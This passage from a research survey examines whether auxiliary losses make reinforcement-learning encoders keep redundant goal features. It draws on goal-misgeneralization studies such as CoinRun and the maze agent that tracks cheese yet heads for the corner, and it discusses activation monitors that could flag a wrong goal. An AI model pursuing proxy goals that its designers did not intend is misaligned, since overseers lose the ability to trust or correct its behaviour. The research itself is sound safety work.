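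Ma and colleagues then automated the balance between losses. For each loss Lᵢ, their basic method minimizes Lᵢ/σᵢ + log σᵢ, where σᵢ is a learned number. Setting the derivative with respect to σᵢ to zero gives σᵢ = Lᵢ, so every loss contributes about 1, whatever its original size. The final version adds a constant inside the logarithm so that tiny losses don't get enormous weights. It raised performance on visual robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points, and a version built on the newer DreamerV3 reached a mean of 136.5% of human performance on Atari after 100,000 steps.

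### What a learning curve cannot show

Almost all of these results are scores on the tasks the agents trained on, which cannot show whether an encoder keeps a redundant goal feature. The automated search has the same limit because it ranked losses by their learning curves. The gains in speed are therefore not evidence that auxiliary losses either preserve or discard information about the coin.

Shelhamer and colleagues tested what reward-only training leaves in a network by freezing the features of their trained Atari agents and trying to perform the auxiliary tasks from them. On most tasks, the frozen features gave less than 70% of the accuracy of a fully trained network, and for spotting the misplaced frame in the game Qbert they gave only a third. The researchers concluded that the features were perhaps narrowly tuned to the reward, which supports Trinh and colleagues' suspicion about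 CoinRun. However, they tested only the layer that feeds the policy and value outputs, so earlier layers may have kept more.

Defenders of discarding detail can reply that it makes agents more robust. Echchahed and Castro report that bisimulation methods cope well with visual distractions, and Ma and colleagues' agents learned better than DreamerV2 in environments with randomly generated colors and backgrounds. (A later section covers how self-predictive and reconstruction losses differ in handling distractions.) Ignoring such changes could also help detect wrong goals, because a novelty detector that read the agent's activations would raise fewer false alarms over new scenery, making real alarms easier to spot.

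Discarding detail works when training shows which details are irrelevant. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the colors and backgrounds varied while the task stayed the same, so the agent had evidence that it could ignore them. CoinRun's training levels provide no such evidence about the coin and the wall, so an encoder built to discard detail might drop the coin.

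## The view that the information is already there and the goal is at fault

An agent can encode the goal feature well and still pursue something else. If this is common, the encoder matters less than the first two views suggest, because the fault lies in how the agent uses what it encodes to choose actions. The best evidence for this view comes from a maze-solving network whose activations researchers examined and edited.

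### A network that tracks the cheese it ignores

Langosco and colleagues trained the network with PPO, on reward alone, to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) collected 5,239 test mazes in which the cheese lay outside that block and the route to it split off from the route to the corner, at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the others it often carried on toward the corner.

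Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse went to the cheese or the corner: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to go for distant cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square seemed to matter even after allowing for the number of steps, although only the number of steps determines how far the mouse has to walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two goals, the cheese and the corner, and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

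They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels that were strongly active at the cheese's location and shifted when the cheese moved. To check that these channels affected behavior, they replaced their activations with those the network produced in a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they carry some other information too.

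A second measurement gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, activations from a random maze shifted the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for a maze with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the shifts were 0.54% and 0.60%. The result may be weaker partly because on most squares the mouse has only one sensible way to go, wherever the cheese is.

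Mini and colleagues changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in one cheese-tracking channel to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

### A stronger signal did not fix the goal

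These edits also help show where the network goes wrong. The mouse sometimes ignored the artificial signal that the researchers had put into the network, particularly when it marked a place far from the route to the top-right corner. The signal was present in those cases, so its absence can't explain the mouse's behavior. This counts against the idea that the mouse ignores distant cheese because the channels register it only faintly.

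Another experiment supports this view. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding it. Adding the vector should have strengthened the cheese signal, but it did not make the mouse more likely to go there. The signal may already have been as strong as the later layers could use. Either way, amplifying what the network encoded about the cheese did not correct its goal.

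The network's design probably explains part of this. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so a filter that learns to detect cheese in the corner will also detect it elsewhere. The final layers, which turn the map into an action, have separate weights for each position, and those weights were never trained to respond to cheese at the bottom right. Such a network could easily detect cheese in new places without pursuing it there. Mini and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain both why the activations moved with the cheese and why the agent ignored it.

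### Why the maze differs from CoinRun

Tracking the cheese helped the maze network earn reward, because the cheese's location varied within the 5 × 5 block. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and a mouse that always went to the extreme corner would miss cheese lying down a side passage a few squares away. Locating the coin gave the CoinRun agent no such advantage. The maze result shows that an agent may ignore a feature it encodes, but it doesn't show that an agent will encode a feature it never needed.

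Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these maze networks, with cheese regions ranging from a single square to 15 × 15. The single-square version is the closest match to CoinRun. Mini and colleagues report that the networks trained with 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 block, but the search for cheese-tracking channels was in the network trained with a 5 × 5 region. Agents trained with larger regions generalized better, though they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Limited variation seems to have worked better in CoinRun, where Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

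Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector in their CoinRun agent, which suggests that a network may encode a feature even when it is redundant. In *Understanding RL Vision*, they propose that networks develop recognizable features when training varies at the corresponding level of detail. CoinRun shuffles objects into new layouts, so the agent has to recognize them instead of memorizing a route. Two raters found between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers consider the hypothesis highly unproven. It also requires a feature to be relevant to the task, and it is unclear whether the coin is.

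More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on a language model as it navigated a grid toward a goal. The activations contained a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. As in the maze, the agent needed the goal's location for its task, so this too is evidence about useful features, not redundant ones.

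### Which features acquire value

If the agent encodes several features that could define its goal, something has to determine which one it pursues. Brown and Young studied this in maze agents whose goal objects each combined one of three colors with one of four shapes. The agents had coherent preferences between unfamiliar pairs of objects, and these preferences depended on both the features and the order of training.

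Shape generally attracted agents more than color did. Crosses attracted them most, and black, which was also the color of the maze walls, attracted them least. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. The reward had been correct in every case and did not favor either feature of the goal object.

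Goals learned early also persisted after the reward changed. Brown and Young trained one agent on a blue diamond and then for another 3 million steps on a red cross. It still went for blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It must still have encoded blue and diamond shapes, because otherwise it could not have told those objects apart from the rest. Training on a new reward had therefore not removed information that the agent no longer needed to earn reward.

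Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal object raises this sum to a target by dividing the needed increase among the object's features. Suppose the target is 2 and the values of all features rise equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, the agent already values it at 1 because it is red, so training adds only 0.5 each to red and diamond, which end at 1.5 and 0.5. If the first goal had been a blue cross, red and diamond would both have started at 0 and ended at 1.

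The full model allows features to be learned at different speeds and to affect one another. Started from zero, the fitted model gives the cross about 67% of a red cross's value, but the diamond only about 44% of a red diamond's. This reproduces the difference between the two agents. With one set of 57 parameters for 298 agents, the average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes are equally likely. Fitting the feature values separately to each agent gave an error of 0.125, so the shared model achieved most of the improvement possible for a model of this kind.

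On this view, the agent learns the wrong goal because of how training assigns value to features, and preserving more features would not necessarily change how that value is assigned. It might even give the agent more proxies that it could learn to pursue.

But Brown and Young did not probe their networks, so an undervalued feature may also have been poorly encoded. They relate the low value of later features to gradient starvation, the process by which the wall could keep the coin from gaining any weight. This explanation would fit the first view just as well. They also trained each agent only once, with a single algorithm and architecture. Reversing the order of two goals could change an agent's preferences considerably, but a version of their model that ignored order did almost as well overall, with an error of 0.153.

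### Competent agents and models of the world

Mathematical results give a more general reason to expect rich information inside capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an input and can pursue many different ones. A goal may have up to n steps, and the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent's choices can work out how its world behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ satisfies

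|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. It shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or masters longer goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two tasks. Suppose a lever sometimes jams, and the agent must pull it 100 times. The agent can commit to the lever jamming at most k times or to it jamming more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. As k rises from zero, the agent's choice switches when k is near the typical number of jams, and dividing that value of k by 100 gives an estimate of the probability of a jam. The agent could not make all these choices well unless its policy somehow contained that probability.

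Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its world and never acts randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that act randomly, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate.

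Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract the model from an agent's Q-values instead. A Q-value is the expected return after an action, which here also depends on the goal g. It should satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, r is the reward and V is the value of the next state. Ordinary Q-learning uses experience of the world to find Q. Letcher and colleagues hold Q fixed and solve for P. Every goal adds another equation about the same P, so an agent with more goals reveals more about its world.

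They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had learned to move its fingertip to four positions. The agent's Q-values were rough, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them was very accurate, with an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching a target speed, although the original agent had only had goals about position. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

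In another experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a car to various positions on a hill and another to reach various speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Agents with quite different goals can thus contain nearly the same knowledge, including the same mistakes, so such a model may reveal little about an agent's goal. A better world model would not have helped either agent identify the goal its designers intended.

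### Why an agent with one goal escapes

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to the CoinRun agent because the agent has a single fixed goal. They also prove that an agent whose goal depends only on the next state can behave optimally with a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities. CoinRun requires looking further ahead, but reaching one goal by a long route is still much less demanding than achieving many different goals.

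Letcher and colleagues show that the Q-values for one goal can leave out information about the world. In a deterministic maze with a reward only at the end, a square d steps from the goal has value γᵈ. Two squares at the same distance therefore have the same value, and you can't tell from the Q-values which of them an action leads to. In a finite, deterministic world, one goal would be enough to identify the world for almost any reward function, such as one that gave every state a slightly different random reward. Game rewards that are zero nearly everywhere can be exceptions. When actions have random effects, some worlds can't be identified from one goal, even with the Q-values of every possible policy.

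An agent that the theorem doesn't cover may still have the information. The maze network also had a single goal, yet it tracked the cheese. The proofs concern what someone can infer from an agent's choices or Q-values, but its hidden layers may contain facts that affect neither.

Giving the CoinRun agent many goals would not necessarily solve the problem either. If the coin were still always beside the wall in training, the agent could master every goal available there without learning what happens when the coin is elsewhere. The theorem guarantees knowledge of the environment in which the agent is competent, and that environment does not include levels with a moved coin. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

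### What a monitor still needs

Supporters of the first view can accept nearly all of this and still want a richer representation. A monitor that reads activations needs the network to represent the goal feature, whether or not the agent values it. Trinh and colleagues were concerned with an agent that could not use the coin to decide when to ask for help. In the maze network, a monitor with more information might read the cheese's position from the tracking channels, compare it with the mouse's route, and raise an alarm when the mouse passed the turning. Editing those channels can redirect the mouse, so they would also allow a partial correction without retraining.

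Such a monitor would work only because someone had already decided that the cheese was the goal. Mini and colleagues knew what to look for when they examined the 128 channels. Neither the channels nor an accurate world model would supply that judgment, but a monitor of this kind could not act on it unless the agent encoded the feature.

The two views therefore conflict mainly over how often reward-only training leaves a redundant feature in the network. A researcher could test this directly by probing whether each of the maze networks tracks the cheese when it is outside the region used in training, starting with the network whose cheese never moved during training. If that network's activations still tracked the cheese, an auxiliary loss would add little. Otherwise, the loss might create a signal that a monitor could read, even if the mouse still ran to the corner.

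## What each kind of loss requires a network to keep

Whether an auxiliary loss makes an encoder keep information that a monitor could use depends on the loss. Some losses can be minimized only if the encoder keeps information about nearly everything on the screen, while others require very little. An encoder can always keep more than its loss requires, so a proof that a loss permits discarding information about the coin doesn't show that a trained network will discard it.

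### Reconstruction and the size of the coin

A reconstruction loss needs a second network, the decoder ψ, which produces a copy ô = ψ(φ(o)) of the observation o at each training step. The loss adds up the squared differences over all pixel values p:

L_rec = ‖ô − o‖² = Σₚ (ôₚ − oₚ)²

The error passes back through the decoder into the encoder. World models often include this error in their loss. The world model in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds it to the errors in predicting the reward and the end of the episode.

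To bring this loss to zero, the encoder must give different representations to any two training images that differ, because the decoder can draw only one picture from each representation. It therefore can't drop anything that varies independently on the screen, whether or not the reward depends on it. (If the coin always lies beside the wall, a decoder that knows where the wall is can draw both.)

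Real encoders don't reach zero error because the representation is much smaller than the image. Which details they keep depends on how much leaving each one out adds to the error. A 64 × 64 frame has 4,096 pixels, and a coin that fills a 4 × 4 square covers 16 of them, or 0.39%. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and leaving out the coin makes each of its pixels wrong by 0.5. The missing coin then adds 16 × 0.5² = 4 to the loss in each color channel. An error of only 0.031 at every pixel adds about as much, since 4,096 × 0.031² ≈ 4. An encoder with limited capacity therefore reduces the loss about as much by removing that small error across the frame as by recording the coin. If the coin is in view in only one frame out of ten, its average contribution is ten times smaller.

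In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) trained a version of the Dreamer agent to move the tip of a simulated robot arm to a target, and varied the size of the mark that showed the target on the screen. When the mark was less than five pixels across, the model struggled to predict its position and the policy struggled to reach it. The reward was the negative distance to the target, so the model was losing information that affected the reward in every episode. It would be even more likely to lose a redundant coin, which it doesn't need for predicting reward.

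The same thing happened when Ferraro and colleagues removed the mark and supplied the target's coordinates as numbers alongside the image. Two or three numbers add very little to a loss computed mostly from pixels. When they passed the coordinates directly to the policy and also used them to calculate the reward, Dreamer's average score on the arm task rose from 0.27 to 0.80, where 1 is expert performance. The agent could evidently use the target's position when it didn't have to rely on the representation for it. Giving the target more weight in the reconstruction loss also helped, but the right weight may differ between environments.

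Large moving backgrounds make the problem worse. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) shows DreamerV3 modeling a distracting background while failing to model the hind leg of the simulated cheetah it was controlling. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) describes image reconstruction as a rich and direct learning signal, but only if irrelevant parts of the image don't dominate it.

An agent can score highly in a game even if its world model has not captured the game's small objects. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn world models, froze each model and used it to generate video of the game. In these videos the ball vanished, turned around in mid-air or passed through a paddle. One agent, DIAMOND, scored 19.7 in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. A new policy trained entirely inside DIAMOND's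 frozen model scored −9.6. For STORM, another of the agents, the score fell from 18.7 to −21. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models may mainly have supplied extra practice close to what the agent was already doing, while fresh experience continually corrected them.

They suspected that the ball contributed too little to the training signal, so they added a reconstruction loss for the ball alone:

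L_ball = Σₚ mₚ(oₚ − ôₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ)

Here mₚ is 1 for pixels that belong to the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the number of ball pixels makes the loss depend on the average error over the ball, not on the ball's size. Lu and colleagues trained each type of model with and without this term on the same recorded games. For four of the five types, policies trained inside the model with the term scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher in the real game than those trained inside the model without it. STORM stayed at −21, mainly because its model responded badly to the player's actions. No policy came close to a score of 21.

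A ball's disappearance from generated video is only indirect evidence about the encoder, because the model may have encoded the ball and then lost it while predicting later frames. The improvement suggests that the ordinary loss gave the ball too little weight. But the remedy works only for objects chosen in advance, so it can't preserve a feature whose importance the designers overlooked.

Another remedy is to do without the decoder. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, kept most of DreamerV3 but replaced the reconstruction loss with one that compares two vectors inside the network, the encoded image and a projection of the model's memory of the game so far:

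L_BT = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over a batch of training data, between the ith number in one vector and the jth in the other. The first term makes the two vectors agree, and the second, with weight α, discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. The loss contains no pixel errors, so a large background doesn't automatically count for more than a small object. The method did about as well as DreamerV3 on standard control tasks, and substantially better on new tasks in which Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects, in one case to a third of their original size. These scores don't measure the representation directly, but an agent would struggle to reach a randomly placed target it hadn't encoded.

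### Contrastive losses and the easiest feature

At each step of contrastive training, the network encodes an observation x, a matching observation x⁺ and m others that do not match, x₁⁻ to xₘ⁻, each as a vector of length 1. The standard loss, InfoNCE, is

L_NCE = −log [ e^{φ(x)·φ(x⁺)/τ} / ( e^{φ(x)·φ(x⁺)/τ} + Σᵢ e^{φ(x)·φ(xᵢ⁻)/τ} ) ]

The dot product φ(x)·φ(x⁺) is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The fraction is the probability of picking the true match if more similar observations are more likely to be picked. A smaller temperature τ gives more weight to the non-matches that are hardest to tell from the match. Training moves matching vectors closer together and the others farther apart.

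The encoder needs only enough information to find the match. Suppose it relies on background color, which gives the match a similarity of 1 and each of 100 non-matches a similarity of 0. With τ = 0.1, the loss is log(1 + 100/e¹⁰), or about 0.005. Since the loss can't go below zero, learning about the coin as well could reduce it by at most 0.005. Relying on the background therefore leaves almost no error from which to learn about the coin. Relying on the wall can have the same effect when an agent learns from reward.

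Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, call this feature suppression. By their strict definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, so no probe could recover the feature. They proved that suppression is possible even at the minimum loss. With an unlimited number of non-matches, an encoder minimizes the loss if it gives matching observations the same representation and spreads its representations evenly over the sphere of possible vectors. If each feature is spread evenly over a sphere of that dimension, an encoder can do both by encoding only one feature, and the loss is the same whichever feature that is.

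In experiments, encoders with a lower loss sometimes kept less information about some features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images of objects that varied in color, shape and texture, with ten possibilities for each. Those with lower losses tended to make color easier to predict from their representations, but shape and texture harder to predict. In photographs with handwritten digits laid on top, a better representation of the digit came with a worse representation of the object in the photograph. The size of this effect depends on the training method. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports a score of 0.10 for one such feature under SimCLR and 0.77 under MoCo-v2.

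Designers have some control over which features survive, because they choose the pairs. Robinson and colleagues proved that if an observation, its match and all the non-matches share a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses that feature. The representations must spread evenly over the sphere for each value of the shared feature, so their distribution is the same whatever the value. If all the frames in a comparison come from one CoinRun level, for example, recording their shared scenery doesn't lower the loss. The encoder has to use what differs between frames, such as the agent's position. This may be a good way to remove irrelevant scenery, but it would also remove a coin that appeared in the same place in every frame.

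Making the comparisons harder changed which features the encoders learned, but they still suppressed some. When Robinson and colleagues lowered the temperature or chose non-matches that resembled the original image, shape and texture became easier to predict and color became harder. They had more success altering the representations during training to make the features the encoder currently relied on less useful, then training it on both the altered and unaltered versions.

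*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) also finds that training can get stuck at a solution that omits some features, with a loss very close to the minimum, even when the representation has room for them. The paper adds a predictive loss that forces the network out of such solutions. However, Robinson and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which adding reconstruction to a contrastive loss rescued some features at the expense of others.

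When the matching pair is two altered copies of one image, as in CURL, the alterations also determine what the encoder keeps. The loss falls when the two copies have the same representation, so the encoder does better if it ignores whatever the alterations change. Random color changes teach it to ignore color, which would be harmful if color were the main way to tell a coin from other objects. Morihira and colleagues warn about this, and they also warn that randomly shifting the image can discard small objects. The designer who chooses the alterations decides before training which differences don't matter, and could get this wrong in the same way as the agent.

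### Self-prediction and the risk of collapse

In a self-predictive loss, a small predictor g uses the current representation and the agent's action aₜ to guess the next representation:

L_self = ‖ g(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − sg[φ(oₜ₊₁)] ‖²

The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the next representation as a fixed target and updates the network only through the prediction. Many agents compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder instead of the latest version. For vectors scaled to length 1, the cosine loss that Schwarzer and colleagues used in SPR is the same as this squared distance, up to a constant factor and offset.

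An encoder that gives every observation the same representation can predict its future representations perfectly, so it achieves a loss of zero while keeping no information. Researchers call this collapse. Without the stop-gradient, training could also change the target and reduce the error by drawing all the representations together. The stop-gradient prevents this, but a constant representation still has a loss of zero.

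Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explained why training nevertheless avoids collapse in a simplified setting with a fixed policy and linear networks. Let the rows of a matrix Φ be the representations of the states, let T contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and let G be the predictor. If all states are equally common, the prediction errors form the matrix E = ΦG − TΦ. Suppose that the predictor learns so fast that it is always the best one for the current representation. By the usual property of least squares, its remaining errors are then uncorrelated with the features, so ΦᵀE = 0. With the stop-gradient in place, training moves Φ in the direction −EGᵀ. The resulting rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is proportional to

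−ΦᵀEGᵀ − GEᵀΦ = 0.

Because ΦᵀΦ is constant and contains the lengths of the columns of Φ and the angles between them, columns that start out different can't merge. In simulations on randomly generated worlds, the columns began to merge when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Some collapse also occurred with larger training steps, which the proof doesn't cover.

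Tang and colleagues then examined what the surviving features represent. If T is symmetric, meaning that each move is as likely as its reverse, training pushes the representation toward the eigenvectors of T with the largest absolute eigenvalues. These are the patterns that best predict the next step. A two-valued feature that switches with probability q at each step has an eigenvalue of 1 − 2q and adds the square of that number to the objective. A light that changes state on 5% of steps has an eigenvalue of 0.9 and adds 0.81. One that changes on 90% of steps has an eigenvalue of −0.8 and adds 0.64, because frequent switching is also predictable. A light that flickers at random, changing on half of steps, has an eigenvalue of 0 and adds nothing. *On the Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) had already connected various auxiliary tasks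 to this kind of decomposition.

This is promising for the coin, which is very predictable because it stays in place throughout a level, and its size in pixels doesn't appear in the calculation. But the walls and scenery stay in place too, and the representation has limited room for all these features. The analysis also gives each state its own input, so it doesn't address the problem of spotting a few yellow pixels in an image. Training also doesn't always reach the best eigenvectors. Tang and colleagues found a two-state example in which it stops elsewhere and a three-state example in which it makes almost no progress. Adding a second representation that predicts backward in time fixed the three-state example.

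### How much more than reward each loss demands

In practice, agents usually learn from self-prediction and reward together. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, worked out what a representation must contain when it satisfies such combinations perfectly. They compared three standards:

- An observation-predictive representation is enough to predict the expected reward and the next observation.
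- A self-predictive representation is enough to predict the expected reward and the next representation.
- A value-sufficient representation is enough to predict the best return the agent can get after each action.

Any representation that meets one of these standards also meets those below it, but not necessarily those above it. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims at value sufficiency. Ni and colleagues proved that adding self-prediction is enough to reach the middle standard. No separate loss for predicting reward is needed, because the reward can be computed from the values of the current and next representations.

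The first standard can require a network to keep a redundant goal feature that the second allows it to drop. If a coin is visible on the screen and its position varies, a representation can't predict the next observation without encoding the coin. But if neither the reward nor the rest of the representation depends on the coin, a self-predictive representation can leave it out. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect a network with enough capacity to keep the coin under observation prediction than under self-prediction.

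That extra demand hurts performance when observations contain a lot of noise. Ni and colleagues trained simulated walking robots on readings of their joints and added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As the noise increased, performance fell much faster in agents that predicted observations than in agents that predicted their own representations. Agents with no auxiliary loss did worse than either, which surprised the researchers because these agents did not have to predict the noise. On 20 grid puzzles with clean observations and a reward only for finishing, observation prediction worked best, followed by self-prediction and then reward alone. Ni and colleagues therefore suggest self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with sparse rewards. CoinRun has both sparse rewards and cluttered images, and the experiments did not include complex tasks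 with pixel images, so it is unclear which advice applies.

They also confirmed that collapse matters in real agents. When walking robots were trained without the stop-gradient, their 50-number representations used an estimated number of independent directions well below 50, and the robots earned less reward. On the grid puzzles, a slowly updated copy of the encoder preserved more directions than a stop-gradient alone.

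*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) examines why agents usually did better with self-prediction when theory suggested that reconstruction should produce better features. Voelcker and colleagues found that which loss works better depends on whether it trains the encoder alone or together with a reward-based loss. Like Ni and colleagues, they studied reconstruction that predicts the next observation instead of copying the current one.

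In linear networks with room for k features, reconstruction alone leads to the top k singular vectors of the transition matrix, which earlier work showed to be the best general-purpose features when nothing is known about the reward. Self-prediction alone tends toward the matrix's top k eigenvectors, which are often less useful. The two sets of vectors coincide if the matrix is symmetric.

Adding a reward-based loss to the encoder's training changes the comparison between self-prediction and reconstruction. Any set of features that can predict its own next values is a stationary point of self-prediction, meaning that this loss no longer changes the features. If such a set also contains everything needed to predict the return, self-prediction doesn't pull the encoder away from it. Reconstruction still pulls the encoder toward the top singular vectors. If these leave out something the reward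 depends on, training on the combined loss can't settle on the features that give the most accurate values.

For example, suppose an encoder can represent either a moving background or a ball that determines the reward, but not both. The ball's next position follows from its current one, so an encoder that records only the ball can satisfy both self-prediction and the reward-based loss. A reconstruction loss would still penalize that encoder for every part of the background it gets wrong. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a good solution exists for self-prediction in their setting, but not that training always finds it.

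Voelcker and colleagues argue that self-prediction helps an agent learn because the features it preserves depend largely on the reward. If training on the reward favors the wall, the network can achieve a low self-prediction loss without representing the coin. Reconstruction is less compatible with the reward because it requires the network to keep information that the reward doesn't depend on, which could include the coin. So although self-prediction makes an agent learn faster, it may be worse than reconstruction at preserving a redundant goal feature. This is an inference from their theory, since they measured learning and not whether redundant features were kept.

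Their experiments partly supported the theory. Self-prediction was a better auxiliary loss than reconstruction in three of five small games modeled on Atari. When the auxiliary loss alone trained the encoder, reconstruction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn anything relevant in several games. In Seaquest, the game with the sparsest rewards, reconstruction worked much better alone than combined with the reward-based loss.

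The theory also implied that self-prediction should cope better with distractions, but this depended on the kind of distraction. When Voelcker and colleagues added random noise to the observations, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. They then added two copies of another game, played by choosing moves at random. This made the tasks much harder, prevented learning in several cases and left no method clearly ahead. Unlike random noise, the extra games had patterns to learn, so predicting them could take up room in the representation.

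### Why the action matters

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which objectives guarantee that an encoder keeps enough information for any reward function. Such a guarantee is close to what one would want for a learner with the wrong goal, since "reach the coin" is one of the possible reward functions. They call a representation sufficient if, whenever two states have the same representation, each action has the same optimal Q-value in both.

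They worked with mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty H about X. If Zₜ is the representation at time t and Aₜ the action, their three objectives are:

- **forward information**, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), which is high if the current representation and action predict the next representation;
- **state-only information**, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), which leaves out the action;
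- **inverse information**, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), which is high if two representations reveal the action that the agent took between them.

Rakelly and colleagues assume that the data come from a policy that reaches every state and tries every action, that training finds the exact maximum, and that the reward depends only on the state. Without the last assumption, forward information can miss something that affects an action's reward but not what happens next. CoinRun's training levels don't meet the first assumption because they contain no moved coins.

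Under these assumptions, they proved that maximizing forward information is sufficient for every reward function. The maximum is I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ, Aₜ), where S is the true state, and an encoder that keeps the whole state reaches it. Any other encoder that reaches it must keep everything in the current state that helps predict the next one. The current state and action can affect future rewards only through the next state, so the encoder also keeps everything that helps predict the return. Two states with the same representation must therefore have the same distribution of returns after each action, and so the same Q-values. The encoder may still discard unpredictable noise.

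The proof fails without the action. Rakelly and colleagues give an example with four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions. From s₀, one action leads to s₁ and the other to s₂, where there is a reward. From s₃, the same two actions lead to the same two places but the other way around. From s₁ and s₂, the agent goes back to s₀ or s₃. If it chooses its actions at random, s₀ and s₃ have the same distribution of next states, and an encoder can merge them without losing any state-only information:

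| Encoder | State-only information | Forward information |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four states apart | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 0 = 2 bits |
| Merges s₀ and s₃ | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit |

*Each entry is the uncertainty about the next representation minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the current one, with or without the action.*

An agent that uses the merged representation can't tell which action leads to the reward, so its best return is half of what it could be if the states were kept separate. Merging the states reduces forward information from 2 bits to 1, so maximizing forward information would prevent the merge.

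Inverse information fails for a different reason. To work out which action the agent took, an encoder needs to track only what the agent controls. In Rakelly and colleagues' example, a self-driving car's encoder might drop the color of a traffic light because the car doesn't affect it. A stationary coin in a level is also outside the agent's control until the agent touches it. Training the encoder to predict the immediate reward too doesn't solve the problem, because two states can have the same immediate reward but require different actions.

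The guarantee for forward information does not carry over to the usual self-predictive loss, even though both involve predicting the next representation from the current one and the action. Forward information is H(Zₜ₊₁) − H(Zₜ₊₁|Zₜ, Aₜ). The first term rewards the encoder for producing varied representations, and the second penalizes unpredictable ones. The self-predictive loss has a counterpart only to the second term, so a constant representation minimizes it despite having zero forward information. A contrastive loss that includes the action is closer to forward information, because the non-matching examples force the representations to differ.

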